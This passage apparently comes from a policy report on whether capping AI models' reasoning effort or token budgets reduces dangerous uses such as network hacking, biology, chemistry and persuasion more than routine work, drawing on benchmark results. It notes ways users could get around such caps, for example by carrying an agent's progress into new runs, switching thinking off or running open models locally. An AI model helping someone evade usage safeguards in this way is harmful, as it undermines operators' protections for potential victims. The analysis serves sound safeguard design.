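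Published results for the leading commercial models usually compare effort levels instead of token budgets. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs models at several effort levels on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Some tests consist of single questions about science or general knowledge, and others are agent tasks such as working in a terminal, so the scores only partly measure accuracy on single answers.

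The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* with the firm's results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both models came out in September 2026 and have since had successors. The columns may use different versions of the index, so they show how each model's score changes with effort but not which model is better.

| Effort | GPT-6 Astra, score | GPT-6 Astra, output tokens for the whole index | Claude Fable 5.1, score |
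|---|---|---|---|
| max | 57 | 54.3 million | 49 |
| xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 50 |
| high | 55 | 25.6 million | 47 |
| medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 43 |
| low | 43 | 10.3 million | 38 |

Lowering Astra's effort setting from max to high cuts its output by 53% but its score by only two points. Lowering it from max to low cuts output by 81% and the score by 14 points, a quarter of its score at max. Nine of those points are lost between medium and low. Medium is Astra's default, so a cap at medium would change nothing for users who never change the setting, and would lower the score by five points for those who use max. Fable 5.1 also loses about a quarter of its best score at low effort, but its decline is more even.

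With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 45 in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)*. That is two points more than at low effort, if both scores come from the same version of the index. It also wrote 12 million tokens, compared with 10.3 million at low effort, so it may have done some of its reasoning in the visible answers.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a more extreme case, from an agent test made up of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. With the standard software, lowering the effort setting cut Astra's score sharply, from 62.7% at max effort to 17.5% at low and 35.2% with no reasoning. The setting made little difference when the software preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level.

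### A new model turned down, an old model turned up

It is hard to tell from a 14-point fall on an index what a capped model can still do, so it helps to compare the model with an older one whose abilities people already know.

Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 66 with max effort and 58 with low effort on an earlier version of its index. At low effort, the model used about an eleventh as many output tokens. The Decoder lists scores for slightly older models, presumably at their highest settings: 61 for Claude Opus 5, 60 for Claude Fable 5, 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 57 for Kimi K3 and 56 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the index did not change much between the two reports, Fable 5.1 at its lowest setting was slightly better than Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Fable 5, which came out three months before it.

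OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 53 at max effort on Artificial Analysis's index, six points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at max (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis also gives Astra a score of 50 at medium effort, on what appears to be the same version of the index, so Astra at medium still beat Sol at max by about three points. At low effort, Astra would probably have fallen below Sol's max score, judging by the steep last step in the table above.

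Among earlier models, too, a newer one at low effort could match older ones at higher effort. In a ranking that Doroshenko compiled from several benchmarks in April 2026, GPT-5.5 at low effort stood just above GPT-5.2 at high effort and Claude Opus 4.6 at max effort. It led Opus 4.6 by only three rating points, which is close to a tie.

Ord's rule of thumb implies that a tenfold cut in inference compute should undo roughly a year's growth in pre-training compute. Compared with the models on sale, cutting Fable 5.1's output elevenfold appears to have set it back by only a few months. The setback may be shorter because developers also improve their models in ways other than adding pre-training compute, and because some of the reasoning removed was adding little accuracy.

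The loss can be much larger on hard tasks. FrontierCode Diamond is a coding benchmark on which even the best models of mid-2026 failed most tasks. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Fable 5 solved about 11.5% of the tasks at low effort and 30.9% at max, so it solved 63% fewer at low effort. Its low-effort score was below that of Opus 4.8 at xhigh (13.4%) but well above that of GPT-5.5 at xhigh (5.7%). At medium effort, Fable 5 beat every other model at any setting.

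GPT-5.5 scored between 5% and 6% on the same benchmark at every effort level. Almost every task was either solvable at low effort or beyond the model at every level, so capping its reasoning would barely have lowered its score. A flat curve can mean that a task is too easy for a cap to matter or too hard for the model even without one. A more capable successor may have a steep curve on the same task, as Fable 5 did.

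Lowering effort can also have a similar effect to switching to a smaller model. Raschka points out that among the three GPT-5.6 models, Luna, Terra and Sol, a smaller model at high effort sometimes matches a larger one at low effort. An operator who can do either could choose whichever performs worse on the dangerous task and better on ordinary work.

These comparisons suggest a practical standard for a cap. If an operator judged its previous model safe to offer at full effort, it can test that model and the capped new one on the same dangerous tasks, and tighten the cap until the new model does no better. If the previous model was already too dangerous, the operator would have to test hard token limits tighter than the lowest effort setting, and account for the possibility that a user may get better results by switching thinking off.

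## How total token budgets limit long agent tasks

An agent that reasons badly in one model call can test the result, see that it fails, and try again in the next. A total token budget limits how long it can keep doing this. The best evidence on how much this reduces capability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and most of it concerns hacking.

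### Where an agent's tokens go

An agent trying to break into a test server might scan it for open services, read the results, write a script to exploit a weakness, run it, read the error message and correct the script. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of security agents by cost, reports that agents given extra budget on hacking exercises typically explored for longer, ran more commands and had more chances to recover.

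Input tokens use up much of the budget in a long agent task. A model does not retain earlier calls, so the software has to send it the history of the task each time. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* notes that later requests often include much of the earlier conversation.

Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning, commands and results. The model reads 5,000 tokens on the first call, 7,000 on the second and 103,000 on the fiftieth. Over the 50 calls it reads 2.7 million tokens, although the whole conversation is only 105,000 tokens long. After 100 calls the total is 10.4 million, so doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the number of tokens read.

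Software for long tasks usually limits this growth by shortening the history. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, had the model summarise its earlier work whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. This limits the length of each call, so total token use grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

AISI's budgets count everything the model reads, reasons and writes, so an agent with a budget of 50 million tokens produces far less than 50 million tokens of new reasoning. An operator could leave cached input, which is text the server already processed in an earlier call, out of the count. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) argues that this choice barely affects the shape of the curve on very long tasks, because the totals with and without cached input end up growing in proportion. The choice does change where the operator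 should set the cap.

### A success rate for every budget

McFadyen and colleagues measure an agent's performance with a cumulative success curve, which gives the share of runs that have succeeded by the time they have used a given number of tokens:

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here t is the token budget and N is the number of runs. The score sᵢ is 1 if run i eventually succeeds and 0 otherwise, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the run has used when it first succeeds. The term 1(κᵢ ≤ t) is 1 if the run first succeeds within the budget and 0 otherwise.

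In a hypothetical set of five runs, each limited to 50 million tokens, three succeed, after using 0.8 million, 4 million and 30 million tokens. The success rate is therefore 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% with 10 million and 60% with 50 million. A cap of 10 million would lower it from 60% to 40%.

One set of long runs is enough to estimate the effect of every smaller cap, as long as the agent would have behaved the same way under that cap. An agent that is told it has few tokens might skip some checks and finish sooner, so these estimates are most accurate when the agent is not told about the cap.

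A cumulative curve cannot fall, because a run that has succeeded keeps its credit. It therefore cannot show longer work making a result worse, as the single-answer curves in the previous section sometimes did. This is reasonable for hacking, since an agent that has stolen a password still has it after further work.

### Narrow hacking tasks

AISI's narrow cyber tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. McFadyen and colleagues analysed the results of ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 of these tasks. Each model had five runs per task and up to 50 million tokens per run. All ten were still improving at the limit, by at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in budget.

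AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security testing company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A cap of 10 million would therefore have made few tasks unsolvable for the models. They would also have solved some of the other tasks less reliably, because the number of tokens a model needs for the same task can vary between runs.

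Every doubling of the budget raised the average success rate by about the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(budget)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with a budget of 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds 5.4 percentage points. Halving the budget would lower the model's success rate by only 5.4 points, and a tenfold cut would lower it by 18. An operator has to cut the budget by orders of magnitude to make a large difference.

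Token budgets limit individual tasks more sharply than the average suggests. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, found that the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies fairly little from run to run, when measured on a logarithmic scale. The chance of success on one task therefore climbs steeply over a narrow range of budgets. If that range is near 1 million tokens for some tasks, 5 million for others and 25 million for others, the average rises smoothly. An operator worried about a particular kind of attack therefore needs the curve for that attack rather than the average for a whole test suite.

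Operators cannot rely on cost to limit how many tokens an attacker uses. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at very small budgets, where almost every run fails, and falls as more runs succeed. It rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. A cap set above the budget with the lowest cost per success could save an attacker money by ending hopeless runs early. To make each success more expensive, the cap has to be well below that budget.

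### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI built The Last Ones to test whether an agent can combine such skills in a long attack. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, including stealing login details and moving from one machine to another. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours and later raised the estimate to 20. Real companies would be harder targets, because the simulated network has no defenders and the agent is not penalized for setting off alerts.

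AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The number of steps they completed rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the person running the agent.

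The 59% appears to be a relative gain. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, 16 with 100 million. Cutting the budget to a tenth would therefore reduce this model's average by about six steps, or almost two fifths.

The steps also differ in difficulty. The best run in the original comparison completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that an expert would need about 6 hours for those 22 and 14 hours for all 32, so the last ten steps held more than half of the work. If a cap stops an agent at step 10, the agent has completed almost a third of the steps but probably much less than a third of the work.

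Completing the whole attack took far more tokens. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. A later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that no model it tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A cap of 10 million would have prevented all these full takeovers, provided the user could not carry the agent's progress into a new run. It would not have prevented the earlier steps, and partial access to a network may still be valuable to a criminal.

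More tokens do not help every model. McFadyen and colleagues found that two of the five models in their analysis of The Last Ones levelled off before 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while the later version of Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

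The same comparison shows why an operator should not copy a spending limit from one model to another. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A $10 cap would stop Opus 4.6 after about 12 million tokens but would not stop DeepSeek V4-Pro before it finished the run.

### Longer human tasks need more tokens

If the number of tokens a task needs depends on how long the task takes a person, an operator can estimate which tasks a cap will prevent an agent from completing. AISI examined 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software engineering tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. For each task, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens that any agent in its data had used to solve it. The data covered 11 models for the hacking tasks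 and 20 for the software tasks.

Tasks that take people longer needed more tokens in both sets, though with a lot of variation. The pattern held even though AISI used only the successful run with the fewest tokens on each task, which suggests that long tasks require the extra tokens and that agents are not merely wasting them.

AISI describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but does not state which of the two quantities is raised to that power. There are two possible readings:

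human time ∝ tokens^(0.7 to 1.0)

tokens ∝ human time^(0.7 to 1.0)

AISI's examples fit the top formula better. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. From a minute to an hour, human time grows 60-fold and token use grows about a thousandfold, so tokens grow faster than time, which is impossible under the bottom formula. The exponent therefore most likely applies to tokens, and the formula gives human time. Some doubt remains because AISI's chart plots tokens against human time, which fits the bottom formula more naturally, and because the examples use very round numbers.

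Cutting the budget to a tenth makes the longest task the model can complete 5 to 10 times shorter if the exponent applies to tokens, but 10 to 27 times shorter if it applies to human time. An operator who wrongly assumed that it applies to human time could expect far more protection than the cap provides.

The relationship may not hold in other fields. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits the same kind of formula to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, and here the exponent clearly applies to human time. For GPT-5.4 at xhigh effort, the exponent was 0.644, so a puzzle that took strong human solvers ten times as long needed about 4.4 times as many tokens. The fit excludes puzzles that the model solved less than half the time, so it can't be used to estimate how hard a puzzle the model can solve.

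The smallest number of tokens used in a successful run is also an imperfect measure of what a task requires. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) uses the same measure, in output tokens, for command-line agent tasks. The median was 24,829 for the harder tasks and 12,388 for the easier ones. But according to the paper, the number also depends on how wordy a model is, which tools it has and how often it retries. A more concise new model can succeed with fewer tokens than any earlier run.

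### From 14 hours to two

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Using an 80% success rate, AISI estimates that cutting the budget for its narrow cyber tasks from 50 million to 2.5 million tokens shortens the time horizon of frontier models from roughly 14 hours to 2.

The budget shrinks to a twentieth and the horizon to a seventh. If the two follow a power law, the exponent is log 7 ÷ log 20, or about 0.65:

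horizon at budget B ≈ 14 hours × (B ÷ 50 million)^0.65

This is close to the bottom of AISI's range of 0.7 to 1.0 and gives another reason to think that the exponent applies to tokens. The formula also gives a rough idea of other caps:

| Total token budget | 80% time horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 14 hours | AISI's estimate |
| 10 million | about 5 hours | formula |
| 2.5 million | 2 hours | AISI's estimate |
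| 1 million | about 1 hour | formula |
| 250,000 | about 27 minutes | formula, well outside the tested range |

An eight-hour hacking task falls between AISI's two time horizon estimates, so a frontier model would complete it more than 80% of the time with 50 million tokens, but less than 80% of the time with 2.5 million. Success at the lower budget would not necessarily be rare, because a model may still complete tasks twice as long as its 80% horizon in a good share of attempts. This leaves a serious gap for an attacker to exploit, since one success can be enough.

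The 14-hour figure is also an extrapolation. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The exact hours are therefore uncertain, but the large drop between the two budgets is well supported, since one recent model's horizon also fell from about four hours to 40 minutes.

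### The same cap weakens as models improve

With a limit of 10 million tokens, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on The Last Ones. Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps under the same limit in February 2026.

The change was even faster on the narrow tasks. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Seven months later, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt under the same cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time and needed more tokens only for the last. These models clearly outperform the two-hour horizon in the example above, which appears to come from a trend line fitted to several models. A cap of 2.5 million tokens barely limited the strongest models of April 2026 on this set of tasks.

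Part of the reason is that newer models need fewer tokens for the same task. According to the regression that McFadyen and colleagues fitted to the narrow cyber tasks, the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens to solve a task of average difficulty as the oldest, released just a year earlier. Newer models also solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently, so even if the cap had been lowered in proportion to the tokens they needed, each new model would have been able to do more under it.

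Before Mythos Preview, AISI estimated that the frontier horizon at 2.5 million tokens doubled every 4.7 months, which makes it almost six times as long after a year. By a rough calculation with the formula above, an operator would then have to cut the budget about fifteenfold, from 2.5 million tokens to about 165,000, to bring the horizon back to where it was. That budget is hardly more than a single call with a long history uses, and a cap that tight would also stop a lot of ordinary agent work.

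A low cap takes more capability away from newer models than it did from older ones. In AISI's data for the past year, the frontier horizon grew along a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. But the capability that remains under the cap also keeps growing. An operator who looked only at how much capability the cap removes could conclude that it was becoming more effective, even though the capped model had just become able to do something dangerous.

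Researchers disagree about whether newer models get more out of each additional token. McFadyen and colleagues found that on the narrow cyber tasks, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in budget. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds no consistent trend in the gain per token across its data, but it does find that performance at a given budget improves over time and that models can make use of ever larger budgets. Either way, models can do more under a fixed cap over time.

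The models of late 2026 continue the pattern. AISI has built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, but that a setup error gave the model a head start.

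Astra also seems to need fewer tokens for each success. OpenAI describes it as significantly more token-efficient than GPT-5.6 Sol on cyber tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* supports this with a test in which the models looked for weaknesses that nobody had planted in real software and hardware. Astra solved more of the challenges than Sol, though it failed most of the medium and hard ones. Its successful runs would have cost substantially less than Sol's at the same price per token.

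### What these results leave open about effort settings

All of these experiments vary the total number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main tests at high or xhigh effort, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, and took the hacking results from earlier AISI tests with similarly large budgets. They did not compare effort levels, so an operator cannot use the fall from 14 hours to 2 to predict the effect of setting the same model to "low".

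Low effort could weaken an agent less than a tight total budget does, because a model that writes less in each call can fit more steps into the same number of tokens. Similarly, the gpt-oss models scored higher at low effort when a strict limit cut off their answers. But low effort could also weaken an agent more than a tight budget does, if the agent chooses its steps badly and more attempts can't make up for it.

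Few published agent results isolate the effect of the effort setting. The FrontierCode Diamond and ARC-AGI-3 results in the previous section do, but the effects differ in direction, and neither benchmark involves hacking.

Two other papers come close. *cua-speedrun* (2026) plots scores against tokens for 56 configurations of desktop-computer agents on one benchmark. The configurations differ in effort level, but also in other ways, such as how the agent receives information from the screen and acts on it. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) fits curves for agents at different effort settings on a security benchmark and a web-browsing benchmark to measure what a group gains from additional members. It describes the public evidence on groups of hacking agents as scarce.

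An evaluator could test this directly by running one model on the same hacking tasks at low and high effort, with total budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, and comparing the success rates for each combination. At 50 million tokens, the difference between low and high effort would show how much capability the effort setting removes when the agent has enough tokens to recover from its mistakes. At 2.5 million, it would show whether low effort reduces success further or offsets some of the cap's effect.

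## Whether caps reduce dangerous uses more than routine ones

To put a number on a cap's selectivity, an operator that cuts a budget from B1 to B2 can compare the share of success that survives on routine tasks with the share that survives on dangerous ones:

selectivity = [R(B2) ÷ R(B1)] ÷ [D(B2) ÷ D(B1)]

R is the success rate on routine tasks and D is the success rate on dangerous ones. A value of 1 means the cap lowers both equally. A value above 1 means it lowers D more, and a value below 1 means it mostly hurts ordinary users.

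Cutting the budget from 100 million tokens to 10 million reduced the number of steps Claude Opus 4.6 completed in The Last Ones from 16 to 9.8, so it kept 61% of its progress. On hard medical questions, models stop improving long before 10 million tokens, so they keep nearly all of their performance under the same cap. The selectivity is therefore 1 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.6. If only complete takeovers count as success, the cap prevents all of them and the selectivity is infinite.

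A cap can also reduce routine uses more than dangerous ones. Claude Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest narrow hacking tasks on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens, so cutting its budget from 50 million to 2.5 million would not reduce its success on those tasks. If the same cut lowers its success at ordinary programming at all, the cut's selectivity is below 1. Selectivity therefore depends on the model, the cut and the pair of tasks, and an operator has to measure it again for each combination.

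### Seven benchmarks under similar conditions

McFadyen and colleagues provide data for such comparisons. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside security, and added AISI's existing results for the narrow hacking tasks and The Last Ones. The study covers 12 models in total. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback and five times without, and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. A second model ended the attempt if it classified three or more consecutive answers as the same.

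The table shows how many percentage points the models gained when their budget rose from the upper end of what published evaluations normally allow to the largest amount tested. The last column gives the approximate average score at the smaller budget divided by the average at the larger one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain | Share retained at the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
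| HealthBench (hard medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 99% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 72% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 81% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 98% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | over 99% |

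The hacking results have no equivalent figure, but, as the previous section described, most models were still improving at the largest budgets.

The uncertainties on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath are almost as large as the gains, seemingly because some models gained far more than others. FrontierMath also contributed only 12 problems, so one or two could shift its result noticeably.

A low enough cap could still hurt programming, even though the two programming benchmarks showed only small gains, because their usual budgets are already in the millions of tokens. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%, but doesn't say whether this is a relative increase or percentage points. A cap of 1 million would leave about 80% of the success achieved at 10 million if the increase is relative, and a little over 60% if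 it is in percentage points.

HealthBench is the clearest example of routine use that a cap would spare. However, the models did not really think for 10 million tokens without benefit, since at least 99.5% of the unsolved attempts ended because the model kept repeating its answer. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, that the automatic grader may have stopped registering improvements, or that their software may have been poorly suited to the task.

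### What feedback adds

In half the attempts, the software showed the model whether each answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned. In the other half, it only confirmed that the answer was saved. Feedback nearly doubled the gain from a larger budget on Humanity's Last Exam, from 8.3 ± 7.5 points to 15.5 ± 12.3. It made almost no difference on FrontierMath, where the gain was 11.4 ± 12.8 points without feedback and 11.9 ± 10.1 with it.

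The number of answers a model may submit also affects its success. On Humanity's Last Exam, success rose by 25.2 points between the first and last submissions with feedback, and by 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, it rose by 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on final success on the other three benchmarks.

Someone with a hard factual question rarely has anyone to check the model's answers, so the gain without feedback is more realistic for that use. A hacker gets feedback from the target, because a stolen password either opens the account or does not. A programmer gets it by running the program. Extra tokens therefore help more with hacking and programming than with most conversations.

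### A cap separates tasks by length and checkability

Like Ord, AISI finds that extra computation seems to help most where work can be checked, and adds that gains may be weaker where feedback is missing, late or unreliable. The length of the task matters as well. Neither property has much to do with harm:

| | Long and easy to check | Short, or hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Breaking into a company network | Scam messages, political manipulation, recalling facts about a pathogen |
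| Routine | Fixing security flaws, large programming projects | Looking up a fact, drafting an email, everyday medical questions |

A cap mainly weakens uses in the left-hand column. It reduces dangerous uses more than routine ones when the dangerous uses are in the top-left cell and most routine uses are in the bottom-right cell.

The division is not strict. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) tests models on forecasts they cannot check at the time. It scores them by R², which measures how much of the variation in the results the forecasts explain. Between the lowest and highest reasoning levels, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. It barely changed for the weaker Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The strongest current models may therefore benefit from reasoning on tasks where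 earlier ones did not, so a cap may affect more of the right-hand column than results from 2025 suggest.

### Attacking, patching and ordinary programming

A cap removes more dangerous capability in hacking than in any other area, but defenders need much of the same capability. A security team fixing a flaw must find it, show that an attacker could exploit it, change the code and test the change. An attacker needs only the first two steps and a way to use the result. A budget too small for finding the flaw stops both, but a slightly larger one might let the attacker finish and leave the defender without a patch.

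Defenders have some advantages that could offset this. They usually have the source code, know how their systems fit together and can give the agent one component at a time. These advantages may reduce the number of tokens defenders need, but the size of the effect is unknown because the benchmarks above do not measure both attacking and patching on the same software.

Even if a cap lowers attackers' and defenders' success rates equally, it can hurt defenders more, because an attacker can profit from one success while a defender needs to find nearly every flaw. In AISI's example, a model's success rate on narrow hacking tasks falls from 30% to 5% when its budget shrinks from 50 million tokens to 2 million. If these rates applied to 50 companies with one flaw each, a criminal who attacked all of them would break into an average of 2.5 instead of 15, but would still have a 92% chance of at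 least one success (1 − 0.95^50), assuming the attempts are independent. A defender using the same capped model would find an average of only 2.5 of the 50 flaws.

Ordinary programming is easier to separate from hacking, because much of it is short. If a cap cut the longest hacking task a model can reliably complete from 14 hours to two, the model could probably still do a ten-minute bug fix. But the cap would also hinder an agent that rewrites a large program, and it would not stop an attack that takes a skilled person an hour.

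### Biological advice and the limits of recall

A person seeking help with a biological weapon may need knowledge more than long calculations. The Virology Capabilities Test, a common test of such knowledge, covers laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test does not measure success in the laboratory or whether a model's help improves a user's work.

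*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) includes novices' accounts of how they used models on biology questions. One participant asked for a procedure and compared it with the answer choices, asked for facts to rule some choices out, and had the model double-check the result. Most of these requests call for recall and explanation, which a cap may leave largely intact.

Neither source compares effort levels, so the best available evidence comes from tests of general knowledge. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions without web access. For most models, more reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as many thinking tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy barely changed.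 On FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts, GPT-5 gained three to five points between low and medium effort but did not improve further at high effort.

Extra reasoning also often made answers worse by leading the model to guess. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, high effort raised the share of wrong answers from gpt-oss-20b by 25 percentage points. In 95% of the new errors, the model had declined to answer at low effort. At high effort, it guessed instead and invented details to support the guess. Capping such a model's reasoning could make its factual advice more reliable, including for someone with bad intentions.

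Zhao and colleagues explain the flat curves with information theory. Reasoning only processes what the model already stores, so it cannot add information about a fact that the model never learned. For a question with m equally likely answers, they derive a lower limit on the chance of error:

chance of error ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) ÷ log m

If the trained model holds no information about the correct answer and there are 1,000 possible answers, its chance of error is at least 90%, however long it reasons.

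Under the formula, reasoning can still help when the model does hold the information. GPT-5 answered 41.4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly at low effort but only 20.1% at minimal effort, where it wrote no thinking tokens. On FRAMES, it fell from 64.9% to 14.6%. A little reasoning helped it retrieve and combine what it knew, and more reasoning added almost nothing. Google's Gemini 2.5 models also scored more than six points lower on SimpleQA with a thinking budget of 256 tokens than with 1,024. An operator would therefore have to cut reasoning to very low levels to affect factual recall much.

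More reasoning can improve a model's answers to factual questions when it has a search tool. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0% with more reasoning when it could search, and its wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using almost 20 times as many thinking tokens did not change its accuracy. A cap might therefore noticeably weaken an agent that searches the scientific literature but have little effect on a chatbot that recites virology from memory.

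### Chemistry responds more strongly

A single scientific subject, such as chemistry, can contain both kinds of task. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini on converting text codes for molecules into their systematic chemical names. Across 180 questions in eight groups, the model answered about 40% correctly at low reasoning effort, 68% at medium and 82% at high.

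*MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 5,111 questions about molecular structure, with tasks such as counting rings, identifying particular atoms or designing a molecule with given features. The larger gpt-oss model scored 26.5% at medium reasoning effort and 47.5% at high. The smaller one scored 27.2% and 35.7%, so the larger model had no advantage at medium effort.

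These results and the search experiment give the following shares:

| Task | Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming molecules | o3-mini | 40% (low) | 82% (high) | 49% |
| Molecular structure | gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% (medium) | 47.5% (high) | 56% |
| Molecular structure | gpt-oss-20b | 27.2% (medium) | 35.7% (high) | 76% |
| Obscure facts, with search | GPT-5 mini | 41.2% | 53.0% | 78% |
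| Obscure facts, no search | GPT-5 mini | no change | no change | about 100% |

A cap could therefore remove half of a model's success on some chemistry tasks, though it is less clear how much protection this offers. Bartmann and colleagues point out that ordinary chemistry software solves their questions trivially, so an agent that can run such software could recover the lost performance. The tasks are also harmless in themselves, and they test skills that medicinal chemists need as much as people designing poisons do.

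*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, observes that the abilities that help legitimate research on infectious disease can also help create biological threats. Any cap tight enough to hinder the creation of such threats is likely to hinder the research too.

### Persuasion and fraud in short messages

Political persuasion does not take a long chain of thought. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive.

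They did not vary effort, but they found that a tenfold increase in training compute added 1.6 points of persuasion. If Ord's rule of thumb held for persuasion, a tenfold cut in inference compute would reduce persuasion by 0.7 times that amount, or about 1.1 points, leaving roughly 90% of the effect. This estimate is loose because Ord's rule comes from quite different tasks.

One of their experiments did use extra inference compute, generating at least 12 replies at each turn and sending the one that a second model expected to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for two open-weight models and an average of only 0.6 for commercial ones. The smaller open-weight model, with 8 billion parameters, became about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign could run a model of that size on its own computers, where no operator's cap applies.

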